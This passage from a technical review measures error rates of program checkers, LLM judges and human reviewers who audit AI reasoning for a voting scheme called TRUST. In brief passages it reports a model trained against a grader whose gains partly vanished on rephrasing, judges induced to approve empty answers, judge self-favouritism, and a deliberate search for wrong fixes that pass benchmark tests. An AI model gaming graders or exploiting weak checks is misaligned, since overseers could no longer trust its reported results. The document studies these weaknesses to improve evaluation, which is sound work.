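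The tests in SWE-bench Verified also pass wrong code, so one benchmark can be both too strict and too lenient. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit by Rajan in which an attacker, allowed several attempts, found an incorrect fix that passed on 28.5 percent of the sampled tasks. This figure reflects a deliberate search for gaps in the tests and is not a false accept rate for ordinary work. Rajan also had a language model write replacement tests, and 61.9 percent of these were defective and rejected the reference solution. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of a checker's errors depends on what it checks and who built it, so knowing the type of checker is not enough to predict it.

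### What a rejection is worth

The weights for separate false accept and false reject rates show the effect of wrongly setting an error rate to zero. Gupta and Joshi report that Cai and colleagues tested a rule-based checker on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and found that it rejected 10.4 percent of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. At those rates, if a team used the checker on 1,000 answers, of which 800 were correct, it would reject about 83 correct answers and accept none of the 200 wrong ones.

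The checker fails 83 of the correct answers and all 200 wrong ones, so 29 percent of its 283 rejections are mistaken. A fail has a weight of ln(1/0.104) = 2.26. A pass is decisive if the false accept rate really is zero. A later section covers how many wrong answers a team must test before it can believe the rate is zero.

Other auditors can therefore overturn a fail. If their errors are independent of the program's, a pass from one of TRUST's human reviewers raises the chance that a failed answer is correct from 29 to 49 percent, and a pass from an LLM judge with a 5 percent error rate raises it to 89 percent. A second opinion is well worth getting on answers the program rejects, but adds nothing on those it accepts.

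The reliability of a rejection also depends on the audited model's accuracy. The same checker's rejections are mistaken 9 percent of the time when half of the model's answers are correct, but 66 percent of the time when 95 percent are correct. So when this checker rejects an answer from a very strong model, the answer is more likely to be correct than wrong.

If the programs in the 13-item election problem also failed 10.4 percent of correct items, the chance that TRUST's voting scheme fails a correct trace at a threshold of 0.75 would rise more than 80-fold, from 0.0011 to 0.092. This is a pessimistic case, because most of those programs would recompute arithmetic rather than match free-form answers, but Huang and colleagues use one error rate for both kinds of work.

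### When zero is a sound assumption

A team can safely assume a zero error rate when the item is already in the form the program reads and the program's rule tests exactly what the team wants to know. This holds for checking whether a file is valid JSON (a common data format), whether 17 × 23 equals 391 and, with the precautions above, whether a given proof establishes a given Lean statement. If any step has to translate, extract or approximate, the team needs to measure two error rates, although one may turn out to be close to zero.

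| Checker | False accept rate | False reject rate |
|---|---|---|
| Exact arithmetic on plain numbers | assume zero | assume zero |
| Computer algebra | near zero without a tolerance, otherwise measure | measure, with missing verdicts kept apart |
| Lean, formal statement given | near zero on a patched version | near zero on the version the proof was written for |
| Lean, statement translated from prose | measure | measure |
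| Answer matching | measure, often small | measure, often 7 to 14 percent on maths |
| Unit tests | measure | measure |

A report of a measured error rate should include the checker's version and settings, the source of the items, and the model that produced them. A new model or a new set of problems can change the rate even if the checker stays the same.

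## How often LLM judges are wrong

Programs cannot check many items, such as a reasoning step argued in prose. TRUST sends many of these items to LLM judges and assumes that each judge votes wrongly 5 percent of the time. Huang and colleagues found much higher rates in their experiments with real LLM auditors. In other studies, researchers have measured error rates from under 1 percent to over 60 percent, depending mostly on the judge's task.

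### From prompt to verdict

An LLM judge is given a prompt that contains the item and an instruction to assess it. The prompt may also include a rubric (a list of criteria), a reference answer, or both. The model writes a response, often an explanation followed by a verdict, and a program extracts the verdict.

An LLM judge's verdict on the same item can vary from run to run. A language model computes a probability for each word it might write next, and a setting called temperature controls how it chooses. At temperature 0 it takes the most probable word, so its output is nearly fixed. At temperature 1 it draws words in proportion to their probabilities, so a judge that gives "pass" a probability of 0.8 will fail the same item in about one run out of five.

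The contents of the prompt can affect a judge's accuracy more than the choice of model. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) asked several models whether the final answer in each of 316 long solutions was correct. They kept the temperature at 0 and varied the help the judge received. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts.

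| Judge | No help | Rubric | Reference answer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 70.9 | 69.0 | 82.3 | 81.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 59.8 | 55.7 | 89.2 | 81.3 |
| Qwen3-Max | 53.2 | 54.4 | 82.9 | 81.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 40.5 | 79.7 | 79.4 |

With a reference answer, the judge only has to compare answers instead of working out for itself whether the answer is right. The reference adds 11 points for GPT-5.2 and almost 40 for GPT-4o-mini, and it changes which judge is best. The rubric barely helps on this task, and adding it to the reference lowers DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score by eight points.

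Unaided, GPT-4o-mini was right 40 percent of the time, which is worse than a coin flip. A judge can score that low by approving nearly every answer when most of them are wrong.

### Which errors repetition removes

Gupta and Joshi call an error random if, given the true verdict, it doesn't depend on the item, and systematic if it depends on some property of the response, such as its format or a keyword. Running the judge again helps only with random errors.

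Suppose 20 percent of a judge's votes are wrong. If the judge has a 20 percent chance of error on every item, the majority of nine runs is wrong only 2 percent of the time. If it is always wrong on 20 percent of the items and always right on the rest, the majority is still wrong on 20 percent. Repeated runs make the result worse on items where a single run is usually wrong, as Condorcet's theorem implies. If one run is wrong 60 percent of the time, the majority of nine is wrong 73 percent of the time.

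Setting the temperature to 0 hides random error without removing it. A judge that is almost evenly split on an item gives the same verdict on every rerun, but that verdict is not much better than a coin flip.

In *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to judge mathematical proofs, ran it eight times on each proof and accepted the proof only if all eight runs passed it. Without this rule, the judge passed 81.4 percent of valid proofs and 23.0 percent of invalid ones. If the eight runs had erred independently, the rule would have passed only 19 percent of valid proofs and fewer than one invalid proof in 100,000. Instead, it passed 79.4 percent of valid proofs and 15.0 percent of invalid ones. The test set had only 94 proofs, so these rates are rough, but the runs clearly tended to repeat each other's verdicts. The rule removed about a third of the false accepts,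 and the rest were systematic.

### Order, length, family and approval

Researchers have documented several systematic errors in LLM judges. Judges that compare two answers tend to favour one position, often the first. They also tend to favour longer answers and answers from their own model family, and their verdicts change with the wording of the prompt.

Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, separate some of these effects with a statistical model of judges that choose between answers A and B:

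log-odds that judge j prefers A on item i under condition c = aⱼ·qᵢ + bⱼ + δ_c + κⱼ_c + ε

Here qᵢ is the preference that the judges share on item i, and aⱼ measures how strongly judge j follows it. The term bⱼ is judge j's general tendency towards A. The condition c might be a swapped order, a stricter rubric or an instruction to look at the evidence first. It shifts every judge by δ_c and judge j by a further κⱼ_c. The last term, ε, is noise, and it is the only term that averaging can be expected to shrink. The shared preference can be wrong. A mistake that all the judges make becomes part of qᵢ, so comparing the judges with each other won't reveal it.

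Evaluation teams can design tests that cancel some of these biases. Chen and colleagues showed each pair of answers in both orders and averaged the results, which cancels a constant preference for one position in a way that rerunning the same order would not. Choosing a judge from an unrelated model family avoids the most obvious form of favouritism. Biases towards length and surface wording are harder to remove because an answer keeps both in either position. Gupta and Joshi describe a case in which researchers trained a model against an automatic grader of reasoning steps, and 43 percent of the gain in the model's score vanished when its responses were rephrased.

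For pass-or-fail voting, the most damaging bias is a lean towards approval, because it raises the false accept rate while leaving the false reject rate low. Gupta and Joshi conclude that LLM judges usually, but not always, lean this way. Some judges can also be induced to approve empty answers, so the error rate can exceed the average when a model gains from a pass.

A panel of different models is often wrong too. Ba and colleagues found that the majority vote of 5 to 17 LLM judges was wrong 19 to 37 percent of the time across five benchmarks. A later section covers mistakes that several LLMs share.

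### Matching an answer to a reference

The strongest support for an error rate of 5 percent or less comes from tests in which LLM judges compare short answers with an answer key. *KCSAT-ML* (2026), a benchmark built on South Korea's college entrance exam, used GPT-5 to decide whether each answer matched the key, then checked its verdicts against an exact rule on 70,431 answers to problems with whole-number solutions. The two agreed 99.31 percent of the time. GPT-5 accepted 351 answers that the rule rejected (0.50 percent) and rejected 132 that the rule accepted (0.19 percent).

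Those percentages are shares of all answers, so the false accept rate depends on how many answers were wrong. If half were wrong, GPT-5 passed 1.0 percent of the wrong answers and failed 0.4 percent of the correct ones. The false accept rate reaches 5 percent only if fewer than one answer in ten was wrong. The researchers saw no systematic tendency to accept or reject, but the false accept rate is higher than the false reject rate unless more than 73 percent of the answers were wrong.

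The check also left out the 26 percent of responses to these problems in which the exact rule could not find a final answer. Those responses are probably harder for a judge too. Even so, GPT-5 would have to be wrong on more than 17 percent of them for its overall error rate to exceed 5 percent.

Narrow extraction tasks give similar results. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), GPT-5.1 judges extracted diagnoses from medical text and decided, for example, whether a model had echoed a clinician's suggestion. A clinician checked the judges, and each had a precision of at least 0.95 and a recall of at least 0.96. If half the cases were positive, each judge's false positive and false negative rates were about 5 percent or lower.

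Error rates rise as answers get longer or less standard. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol sorted answers about little-known facts into three grades and agreed with human annotators 90.1 to 93.4 percent of the time. For all four models it graded, it counted slightly more answers as complete than the annotators did. The difference was largest, at 2.0 percentage points, for GPT-5.6 Sol's own answers, but one gap among four is weak evidence that it favours its own work. Some of the disagreements may be the annotators' mistakes.

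On the long solutions that Chen and colleagues used, GPT-5.2 was wrong 18 percent of the time and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 11 percent, even when given the reference answer. An older model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, was wrong on 9 of 57 answers in a small audit for *Synthetic Contrastive Reasoning for Multi-Table Q&A* (2026). The researchers describe eight of the nine errors as false rejections, but their precision figures would make those eight false acceptances, so it is unclear which they were.

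### Grading against a detailed rubric

Rubrics usually produce scores on a scale, so a false accept rate can't be calculated until someone sets a passing mark. Researchers therefore tend to report Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

*Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) describes a chatbot that answers students' questions about university policy. Human raters and GPT-5.4 scored its answers from 0 to 2, using the same rubric. For groundedness (whether the retrieved documents support the answer), the humans averaged 1.63 and GPT-5.4 averaged 1.67, but kappa was only 0.40. Averages can match even when raters disagree on many individual answers, because lenient and strict mistakes cancel out. For correctness, the humans averaged 1.24 and GPT-5.4 averaged 1.44, with a kappa of 0.14, which is close to chance.

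GPT-5.4 did somewhat better in *ProactBench* (2026), a test of whether assistants anticipate what users need. Its kappa against crowd workers was 0.50 on 258 ratings. The researchers consider this good enough for comparing models' average pass rates, but they don't claim that GPT-5.4 can replace a human rater. A judge may rank models correctly and still be wrong on many single items, which matters for voting because each verdict counts on its own.

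Long reports are even harder to judge. Chen and colleagues measured how often judges agreed with experts when comparing two research reports, counting ties as a separate outcome. On 200 Chinese reports, a rubric raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 47.3 to 71.0 percent. On a newer set of 640 Chinese and English reports, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 35.5 to only 44.3 percent and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's from 44.3 to 57.1 percent. The rubric made both judges less accurate on medical reviews. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI research agents, reports that judges of research output scored below 55 percent and did worst at checking evidence.

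None of these results converts directly into the error rate e in the voting formulas. But agreement this low is hard to reconcile with an error rate of 5 percent, unless the human scores are mostly noise.

### Finding the first wrong step

TRUST's LLM judges check single reasoning steps, so step-level measurements are the most relevant. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) contains 200 solutions that strong models wrote to recent olympiad problems. Mathematicians labelled all 1,860 steps, counting a step as wrong if it contained a mistake or built on an earlier one, and found 58 percent correct.

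Pandit and colleagues report two averages of a judge's accuracy on correct items and its accuracy on wrong ones. One is the ordinary mean m and the other is the harmonic mean h, which is lower when the two accuracies differ. Together they determine both accuracies:

m ± √( m(m − h) )

The formula doesn't show which accuracy belongs to the correct items. For GPT-5, the best judge in the test, it gives these error rates:

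| Task for GPT-5 | Lower error rate | Higher error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail each step | 6% | 21% |
| Pass or fail the whole solution | 6% | 14% |
| Name the first wrong step, or report that there is none | 21% | 37% |

Naming the first wrong step is harder than rejecting a solution, because a judge can correctly reject a solution but pick the wrong step. A judge with a high error rate on this task may therefore still reject flawed solutions. These errors matter when a system sends the rejected step back for correction, since the model may rewrite a correct step and leave the flawed one unchanged.

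On single steps, one of GPT-5's two error rates is close to TRUST's 5 percent and the other is about four times as high. A panel of five GPT-5 judges with a quorum of four passes 97 percent of correct steps and 0.8 percent of wrong ones if the higher rate is for false accepts, but only 71 percent of correct steps if it is for false rejects. Both calculations assume the judges err independently, which is optimistic for five copies of one model.

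Weaker judges do much worse. Pandit and colleagues found that these judges mark nearly every step as correct. GPT-4.1's averages imply that it marked about 2 percent of correct steps as wrong and 86 percent of wrong steps as correct.

These results are from October 2025, and newer judges may do better. In July 2026, Kong and colleagues tested a newer judge, GPT-5.5, on a related question. At its highest reasoning setting, it rejected 73.3 percent of invalid proofs, but the figure falls to 55.1 percent when counting only rejections whose explanation adequately matched the experts' account of the error. About a quarter of its correct rejections therefore came with a wrong or incomplete reason.

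### Grading full proofs

For whole proofs, Kong and colleagues report how often LLM judges pass incorrect ones and how often they fail correct ones. Experts labelled 888 model-written proofs for university-level problems, and 11 LLM judges passed or failed each proof. The table shows four of the judges and the log-odds weights their votes should get.

| Judge | False accepts | False rejects | Weight of a pass | Weight of a fail |
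|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest setting | 26.7% | 21.1% | 1.08 | 1.24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 29.4% | 21.9% | 0.98 | 1.17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 51.0% | 6.0% | 0.61 | 2.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.1% | 3.6% | 0.44 | 2.35 |

At a 5 percent error rate, both weights would be 2.94. A pass from Claude Opus 4.8 on one of these proofs counts about half as much as a vote from one of TRUST's human reviewers, while a fail counts almost as much as three. If valid and invalid proofs are equally common, a pass raises the chance that a proof is valid from 50 to only 61 percent.

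GPT-5.5 makes a different kind of mistake. Kong and colleagues examined 95 valid proofs that it rejected and attributed 94 of the rejections to excessive strictness, such as objecting to a conventional omission or a harmless choice of notation. When it accepted an invalid proof, it had usually missed an unjustified leap or a gap in the argument. Prompting the judge to ignore minor slips might reduce false rejects but could also increase false accepts.

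These rates overstate how often the judges would err on an ordinary batch of proofs. Kong and colleagues kept proofs on which repeated runs of another judge had disagreed, and discarded those that were easy to judge. GPT-5, an older model, had error rates of 6 and 14 percent on the whole solutions in Hard2Verify, where the researchers had not selected for disagreement. The two datasets also differ in their problems and grading rules, so selection may not explain the whole gap. An error rate measured on hard cases is still the right one for a team that sends only its hard cases to the judge.

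### Judging ambiguous language

People often disagree about whether a text is hateful or faithful to its source. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) tests an LLM judge on two sets of model-written text with human labels. On 900 newly generated texts, the judge's accuracy was 0.913, its recall 0.919 and its precision 0.785. If hateful texts are the items it should reject, these figures imply that it passed 8 percent of the hateful texts and failed 9 percent of the harmless ones. On the older set, where only the texts differed, it again passed 8 percent of the hateful texts but failed 18 percent of the harmless ones, twice the false reject rate on the new set.

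Finer scales produce more disagreement. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) scored how faithful generated texts were to the data behind them, using a judge prompt tuned until DeepSeek's verdicts closely followed the human labels. With that prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol matched the human score exactly on 65 to 71 percent of texts, and more reasoning made little difference. On the tuning sample, its scores were within one point of the human score about 88 percent of the time. The two judges tested on fluency, Kimi and DeepSeek, were stricter than people by half a point or more, so the usual lean towards approval does not apply to every criterion.

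Some of this error comes from the labels. In *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), two doctors independently reviewed 2,383 sentences from arguments about surgery and disagreed about whether 479 of them (20 percent) had a problem. Any pass-or-fail verdict on a disputed sentence contradicts one of the doctors, so even a perfect judge would appear to be wrong at least 10 percent of the time, averaged over the two doctors' labels. Researchers could not measure an error rate of 5 percent on such material without first settling or removing the disputed items.

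### TRUST's own measurements

Huang and colleagues tested six open models as single auditors in two experiments. The first used 200 reasoning traces with verified labels for individual steps and final answers. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, a collection of difficult multiple-choice academic questions. The second tested for favouritism, using traces by GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek-R1-1.5B on 200 questions from four domains. The table shows each auditor's accuracy.

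| Auditor | Annotated MMLU-Pro traces | Favouritism test |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.7% | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.4% | 38.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 66.8% | 15.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 64.1% | 21.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 63.8% | 60.9% |
| LLaMA-3B | 52.1% | 16.2% |

DeepSeek-R1-8B has the highest accuracy in the first experiment, at 67.7 percent, and the lowest in the second, at 15.2 percent. That drop is far too large to be due to chance. Its lead in the first experiment could easily be chance, because the top three are within one point of each other and, with 200 samples, each figure has a margin of error of about 6.5 points either way.

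The accuracy figures in the second experiment are strangely low. If the auditors were answering a pass-or-fail question, reversing every verdict from DeepSeek-R1-8B would make it 84.8 percent accurate. The auditors may have rejected nearly every trace when most were correct, or a response may have had to meet some stricter condition to count as accurate. Either way, these figures give a poor estimate of e for the voting formula.

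Huang and colleagues measured favouritism as the rate at which an auditor approved its own traces minus the rate at which it approved the other model's. GPT-OSS-20B scored +44.4 points and DeepSeek-R1-1.5B scored −11.3. These scores mix favouritism with real differences in quality. If GPT-OSS-20B's traces were correct 70 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1-1.5B's 40 percent, the two models would score +30 and −30 even if both audited without error.

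If both auditors noticed the quality gap equally well, the gap would raise one score as much as it lowered the other and cancel out in the average. The average is +16.6 points, so some favouritism probably remains, though much less than 44 points. Huang and colleagues report a lower average, +5.5, because they count four auditors with no score as zeros.

These experiments show that a 5 percent error rate was too low for the auditors TRUST used. On the MMLU-Pro traces, even the best of them was wrong more than 30 percent of the time. The auditors had between 1.5 and 20 billion parameters and are much weaker than GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8, so the experiments don't show how often current leading models would be wrong on the same traces. A strong model might not reach 5 percent either, because strong models miss that figure by a wide margin on other reasoning tasks.

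### Two automatic judges with opposite errors

Gupta and Joshi report a test by Cai and colleagues in which an LLM verifier passed 33.6 percent of wrong answers on the MATH-500 competition problems and failed 16.2 percent of correct ones. On the same benchmark, the rule-based checker from the previous section passed 0 percent of wrong answers and failed 10.4 percent of correct ones.

In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) tested AceMath-7B-RM, which errs in the other direction. It is a reward model, which gives an answer a numerical score instead of a written verdict, and the researchers used a cutoff to turn its scores into passes and fails. The model passed 2.0 percent of wrong answers but failed 39.2 percent of correct ones.

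| | LLM verifier | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| False accept rate | 33.6% | 2.0% |
| False reject rate | 16.2% | 39.2% |
| Weight of a pass | 0.91 | 3.41 |
| Weight of a fail | 1.41 | 0.92 |
| Error rate if 20% of answers are correct | 30.1% | 9.4% |
| Error rate if 80% of answers are correct | 19.7% | 31.8% |

A pass from the reward model is strong evidence, but its fail counts for little more than one of TRUST's human votes. A fail from the LLM verifier is stronger evidence than a pass. The reward model has the lower overall error rate when fewer than 58 percent of answers are correct, and the LLM verifier has the lower rate when more than 58 percent are.

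The two sets of figures come from different tests, so they don't show which model is better. El Mansouri and colleagues used GSM8K, whose school word problems are easier than the problems in MATH-500, and made their wrong answers by changing numbers in correct ones. Natural mistakes may be harder to spot. A lower cutoff would pass more answers, both correct and wrong. A second reward model in the same study passed 21.6 percent of wrong answers and failed 32.4 percent of correct ones, so not all reward models are strict.

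### Where 5 percent holds

| Task | Measured error | Is 5 percent realistic? |
|---|---|---|
| Matching a whole-number answer to a key | under 1% overall | yes, for GPT-5 |
| Narrow extraction from text | about 5% or less each way, if half the cases are positive | yes, for GPT-5.1 |
| Matching long or free-form answers | 7 to 18% overall for recent judges | not yet shown |
| Grading against a detailed rubric | kappa of 0.14 to 0.50 | no |
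| Passing or failing olympiad steps | 6% one way, 21% the other | only in one direction |
| Grading hard university proofs | false accepts 27 to 62%, false rejects 4 to 21% | only for false rejects, by lenient judges |
| Detecting hate speech | false accepts 8%, false rejects 9 to 18% | no |

An error rate of five percent is therefore realistic when the judge has a short, clear target to compare the item with. In TRUST, programs already handle arithmetic and simple matching, so the LLM judges mostly handle steps that require interpretation, where the measured error rates are higher.

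A judge's error rate can vary with problem difficulty even within one task. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge without reference answers that marked as wrong 0.6 percent of correct responses to the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0 percent of those to the hardest quarter. If a team measures this judge's error rate on a mix of easy and hard problems and then uses the judge only on hard ones, the measured rate will be far too low.

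An LLM judge's error rate therefore applies only to a particular model, prompt and kind of item. A team that adds a reference answer, switches to a newer model or moves from school problems to proofs needs to measure both of the judge's error rates again before using them in the voting formula.

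## How often human reviewers are wrong, and why the figure is so high

Huang and colleagues' "representative parameters" include the 30 percent error rate for human reviewers, six times the 5 percent rate for LLM judges. Recent studies of people checking AI output seldom support a rate that high. Experts grading olympiad proofs err on about 5 percent of them, and programmers checking short programs err on under 2 percent. The main exception is a set of hard medical questions, on which doctors misjudged 42 percent of the answers.

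Some figures look high because they measure disagreement between reviewers, which is nearly twice each reviewer's error rate when mistakes are rare and independent.

### Disagreement is not error

Researchers rarely know the correct verdict on every item, so they often give two people the same items and report how often the verdicts match. Suppose that only two verdicts are possible, that both reviewers err at rate e on every item, and that their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right, with probability (1−e)², or when both are wrong, with probability e²:

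P(agree) = (1−e)² + e² = 1 − 2e(1−e)

If A is the measured agreement, the error rate is e = (1 − √(2A−1)) / 2.

| Agreement between two reviewers | Error rate of each |
|---|---|
| 95% | 2.6% |
| 90% | 5.3% |
| 80% | 11.3% |
| 70% | 18.4% |
| 58% | 30.0% |

Two of TRUST's human reviewers would agree on only 58 percent of items, compared with 50 percent for two people tossing coins. On a set with equal numbers of correct and wrong items, their Cohen's kappa would be (1−2e)² = 0.16.

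Part of this result holds even if reviewers' errors are not independent. When two reviewers disagree about a pass or a fail, exactly one of them is wrong, so their average error rate is at least half the disagreement rate. But high agreement doesn't limit how often they are wrong, since two reviewers who pass everything agree perfectly and miss every fault. Shared mistakes, which the next section covers, therefore push the true error rate above the one in the table.

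Reviewers agree closely when they have a clear standard. In *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026), two people independently compared 400 short answers with reference answers and reached a kappa of 0.95. About half the answers were correct, so each person's error rate was about 1.3 percent. On the collection where they agreed least, kappa was 0.85 and the error rate was about 4 percent. In *BLUEX v2* (2026), two reviewers applied yes-or-no criteria to written answers from Brazilian university entrance exams. They agreed on 94.5 percent of 200 verdicts, which implies an error rate of 2.8 percent.

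Older work on preference labelling, where people pick the better of two chatbot answers, is a poor guide to these rates. Often neither answer is correct or incorrect, and one is just more popular. Even if every disagreement meant that one labeller was wrong, labellers who disagreed on 30 percent of pairs would each be wrong on 18 percent.

### Missed faults

For *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues had 13 people grade 5,062 proofs that LLMs wrote for mathematics competitions. Each grader had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stage of their country's selection for it. About 10 percent of the proofs went to two graders, who agreed 90.4 percent of the time. Using the formula above, Dekoninck and colleagues estimated each grader's error rate at 5 percent.

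A coordinator reviewed the disagreements and found that most arose because one grader had missed an error in the proof. If graders made no other kind of mistake, all the disagreements would be about incorrect proofs, which make up 57 percent of the corpus. Graders would then pass about 9 percent of incorrect proofs and fail no correct ones. The overall error rate would still be about 5 percent, but a fail would be conclusive and a pass would have a weight of ln(1/0.093) = 2.38. The actual false accept rate is probably higher, because some errors are hard for everyone to spot, and an error that both graders miss doesn't produce a disagreement.

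Recchia and colleagues measured the two rates directly by comparing experts' verdicts with settled labels. In the surgery row, the expert verdict is the majority vote of three doctors.

| What the experts checked | False accepts | False rejects | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short Python programs | 2.2% | 0.9% | 1.6% |
| Arguments about those programs | 8.4% | 6.6% | 7.8% |
| Sentences about Lojban, a constructed language | 13.3% | 1.2% | 7.7% |
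| Sentences about surgery | 10.3% | 8.5% | 8.9% |
| Sentences about US law | 18.4% | 3.6% | 10.5% |
| Answers to selected medical questions | 55.6% | 8.1% | 42.3% |

In every row, experts passed wrong items more often than they failed correct ones. A likely reason is that a reviewer can pass a faulty argument through a lapse of attention, but has to come up with an objection to fail a sound one.

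Error rates also depend on the work that reviewers must show. Programmers who called a program correct had to write four test cases that it passed, and those who called it wrong had to write one that it failed. Both are hard to do after a quick skim. When reviewers in the same study checked written arguments about the programs, with no such tests for the arguments themselves, the error rate was almost five times as high.

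These rates count a rejection as correct even if the reviewer objected to the wrong thing. Recchia and colleagues also checked whether experts named the recorded fault. When an argument reached the right verdict on a program through faulty reasoning, experts named the fault only 26 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for the best model. Some of this gap arises because experts often described the problem with an argument differently. But TRUST's auditors are meant to catch correct conclusions that rest on bad reasoning.

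Annotators who label single reasoning steps can be wrong more often than any of the experts outside medicine. Gupta and Joshi put the share of wrong labels in PRM800K at about 20 percent.

### Expertise and trust in the model

The doctors could search the internet and reported spending a median of 29 minutes per question, yet they misjudged 42 percent of the medical answers. Recchia and colleagues had picked most of the questions because GPT-4 answered them wrongly, and the doctors read GPT-4's explanation before giving their own verdict.

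Some of the doctors' errors seem to come from trusting that explanation. After 149 questions, the researchers told the doctors that the model was right on only about 20 percent of the set. The main reviewer then agreed with the model less often and matched the official answer on 57.6 percent of the remaining questions, up from 45.6 percent. The other doctors barely changed. The questions before and after the notice were different, which may explain some of the improvement, but the result suggests that reviewers' judgments depend on how often they expect the model to be right.

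The 42 percent figure also depends on the base rate. Most of the doctors' errors were accepting wrong answers, and 160 of the 222 answers were wrong. If 80 percent of the answers had been correct, the same false accept and false reject rates would have produced an overall error rate of 18 percent.

AI help can also improve a review. Partway through their project, Dekoninck and colleagues began giving graders a list of possible gaps in each proof, written by o4-mini, which was told not to give a verdict. The graders reported finding errors faster and more accurately. They agreed with o4-mini's own verdicts about as often as before, so the lists did not noticeably sway them towards its opinion. In an earlier experiment that Recchia and colleagues describe, model-written critiques helped people find about 50 percent more flaws in summaries. A list of suspected faults shows a reviewer where to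 look, whereas GPT-4's explanation gave the doctors reasons to accept an answer that was usually wrong.

Reviewers who lack the expertise to judge an item need not do much harm if they are allowed to abstain. Dekoninck and colleagues let graders skip proofs that were outside their knowledge or too convoluted, and assigned undergraduate problems only to people qualified to judge them. TRUST's formulas assume that every seat votes. A reviewer who understands half the items, errs on 10 percent of those and guesses on the rest has an overall error rate of 30 percent, which would fall to 10 percent if they abstained instead of guessing.

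### Habits, fatigue and pay

Reviewers can also apply the same instructions very differently. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Shin (2026) asked ten raters whether the reasoning in 30 fact-checking records was faithful to the evidence. On a five-point scale, the strictest rater averaged 1.97 and the most lenient 4.68. The strictest marked every record as containing an unsupported claim, and the most lenient marked 5 percent of them. These two disagreed on about 95 percent of the records, and one of them was wrong each time, so their average error rate on that yes-or-no question was at least 47 percent. Across all ten raters, agreement on the five-point scale was barely better than chance.

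After rating the first set in Korean, the same two people rated 200 records in English. The strict rater's average rose to 2.77, and the lenient rater's fell to 3.28. Shin treats these shifts as inconsistency within each rater. The language, topic and texts all changed, so the raters may have been responding to real differences. But their averages moved in opposite directions, which a simple difference in quality between the two sets can't explain. A clearer test of consistency would have the same person rate the same items again after a delay. It would still miss some of the person's errors, since a reviewer with a fixed misconception gives the same wrong verdict both times.

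Fatigue can also change a person's error rate. The 13 proof graders produced more than 5,500 verdicts in four weeks, or about 15 a day each, on problems that can take a contestant an hour or more. If a grader's attention drops late in the day, their average error rate will be too high for the early verdicts and too low for the late ones.

Payment per vote can also attract the rubber-stamp auditors from the first section, who approve everything. Huang and colleagues warn that a significant share of them can nearly double the rate at which wrong steps pass. To double that rate for a single vote, rubber-stamp auditors must make up 43 percent of reviewers if the honest reviewers pass 30 percent of wrong steps, but only about 5 percent if the honest reviewers pass 5 percent.

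The average error rate can also differ from every individual reviewer's rate. If half the reviewers err 10 percent of the time and the other half vote at random, the average is 30 percent. The careful reviewers should then each get a weight of 2.20 and the random voters zero, but using the average rate for everyone gives each reviewer a weight of 0.85.

TRUST counts deliberate wrong votes separately from honest errors, and a team that measures error rates should do the same. If 10 percent of reviewers are adversaries and honest reviewers are wrong 30 percent of the time, 37 percent of all votes will be wrong. A team that used 37 percent as the honest error rate and then added 10 percent for adversaries would count the adversaries twice. If the 30 percent had instead been measured across the whole pool, adversaries included, the honest error rate would be (0.30 − 0.10)/0.90, or about 22 percent.

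### When no single verdict is correct

Some disagreements remain even when both reviewers have done their work well. In the medical set, most of the doctors had trained in the UK, while the answer key followed US practice. Neither reviewing doctor chose the official answer on 97 of the 319 original questions. Recchia and colleagues set those questions aside because they couldn't tell whether the doctors, the key or the difference in practice was at fault. In the Lojban set, one expert objected that on 18 questions neither answer was grammatical. The other expert explained that Lojban speakers disagree about the rule.

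Counting such cases as mistakes inflates the error rate. Suppose two reviewers agree on 80 percent of items, which implies an error rate of 11 percent. If one item in five has no correct verdict and reviewers split evenly on those, those items account for half of the disagreement. The error rate on the remaining items is then 6.7 percent.

*BenGER* (2026), a benchmark for legal reasoning in German law, handles this problem by testing whether an LLM judge's grades differ from human grades by more than the human grades differ from each other. Three people graded each of 45 solutions without knowing who or what had written it. This test is sensible for legal essays, but it doesn't produce an error rate for the voting formula.

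Reviewers can also seem wrong when the label was made for a different text from the one they saw. In one of TRUST's examples, a tunnel would have taken 180 days to build at the original speed. The model's reasoning reaches 180, but the version that TRUST splits up for auditors ends with "365 days". A reviewer who marked that step wrong would be correct, but would be counted as mistaken under any label for the original reasoning.

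### People and LLM judges on the same items

Several studies compare human reviewers with LLM judges by measuring how often people agree with each other and how often the LLM agrees with people. Whether the two rates are comparable depends on which human judgments the LLM is scored against.

In *QuArch* (2025), 11 experts in computer architecture graded 925 answers from LLMs, and a third expert decided when two of them split between correct and incorrect. The experts agreed 90.9 percent of the time, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed with their consensus 89.4 percent of the time. The researchers call the rates comparable and conclude that the LLM is suitable as a judge. But a consensus contains fewer mistakes than one person's verdict. Two experts who agree 90.9 percent of the time each err on about 5 percent of answers, while a judge that matches a nearly correct consensus 89.4 percent of the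 time errs on about 10 percent. (The calculation ignores the "partially correct" grade that the experts could also give.)

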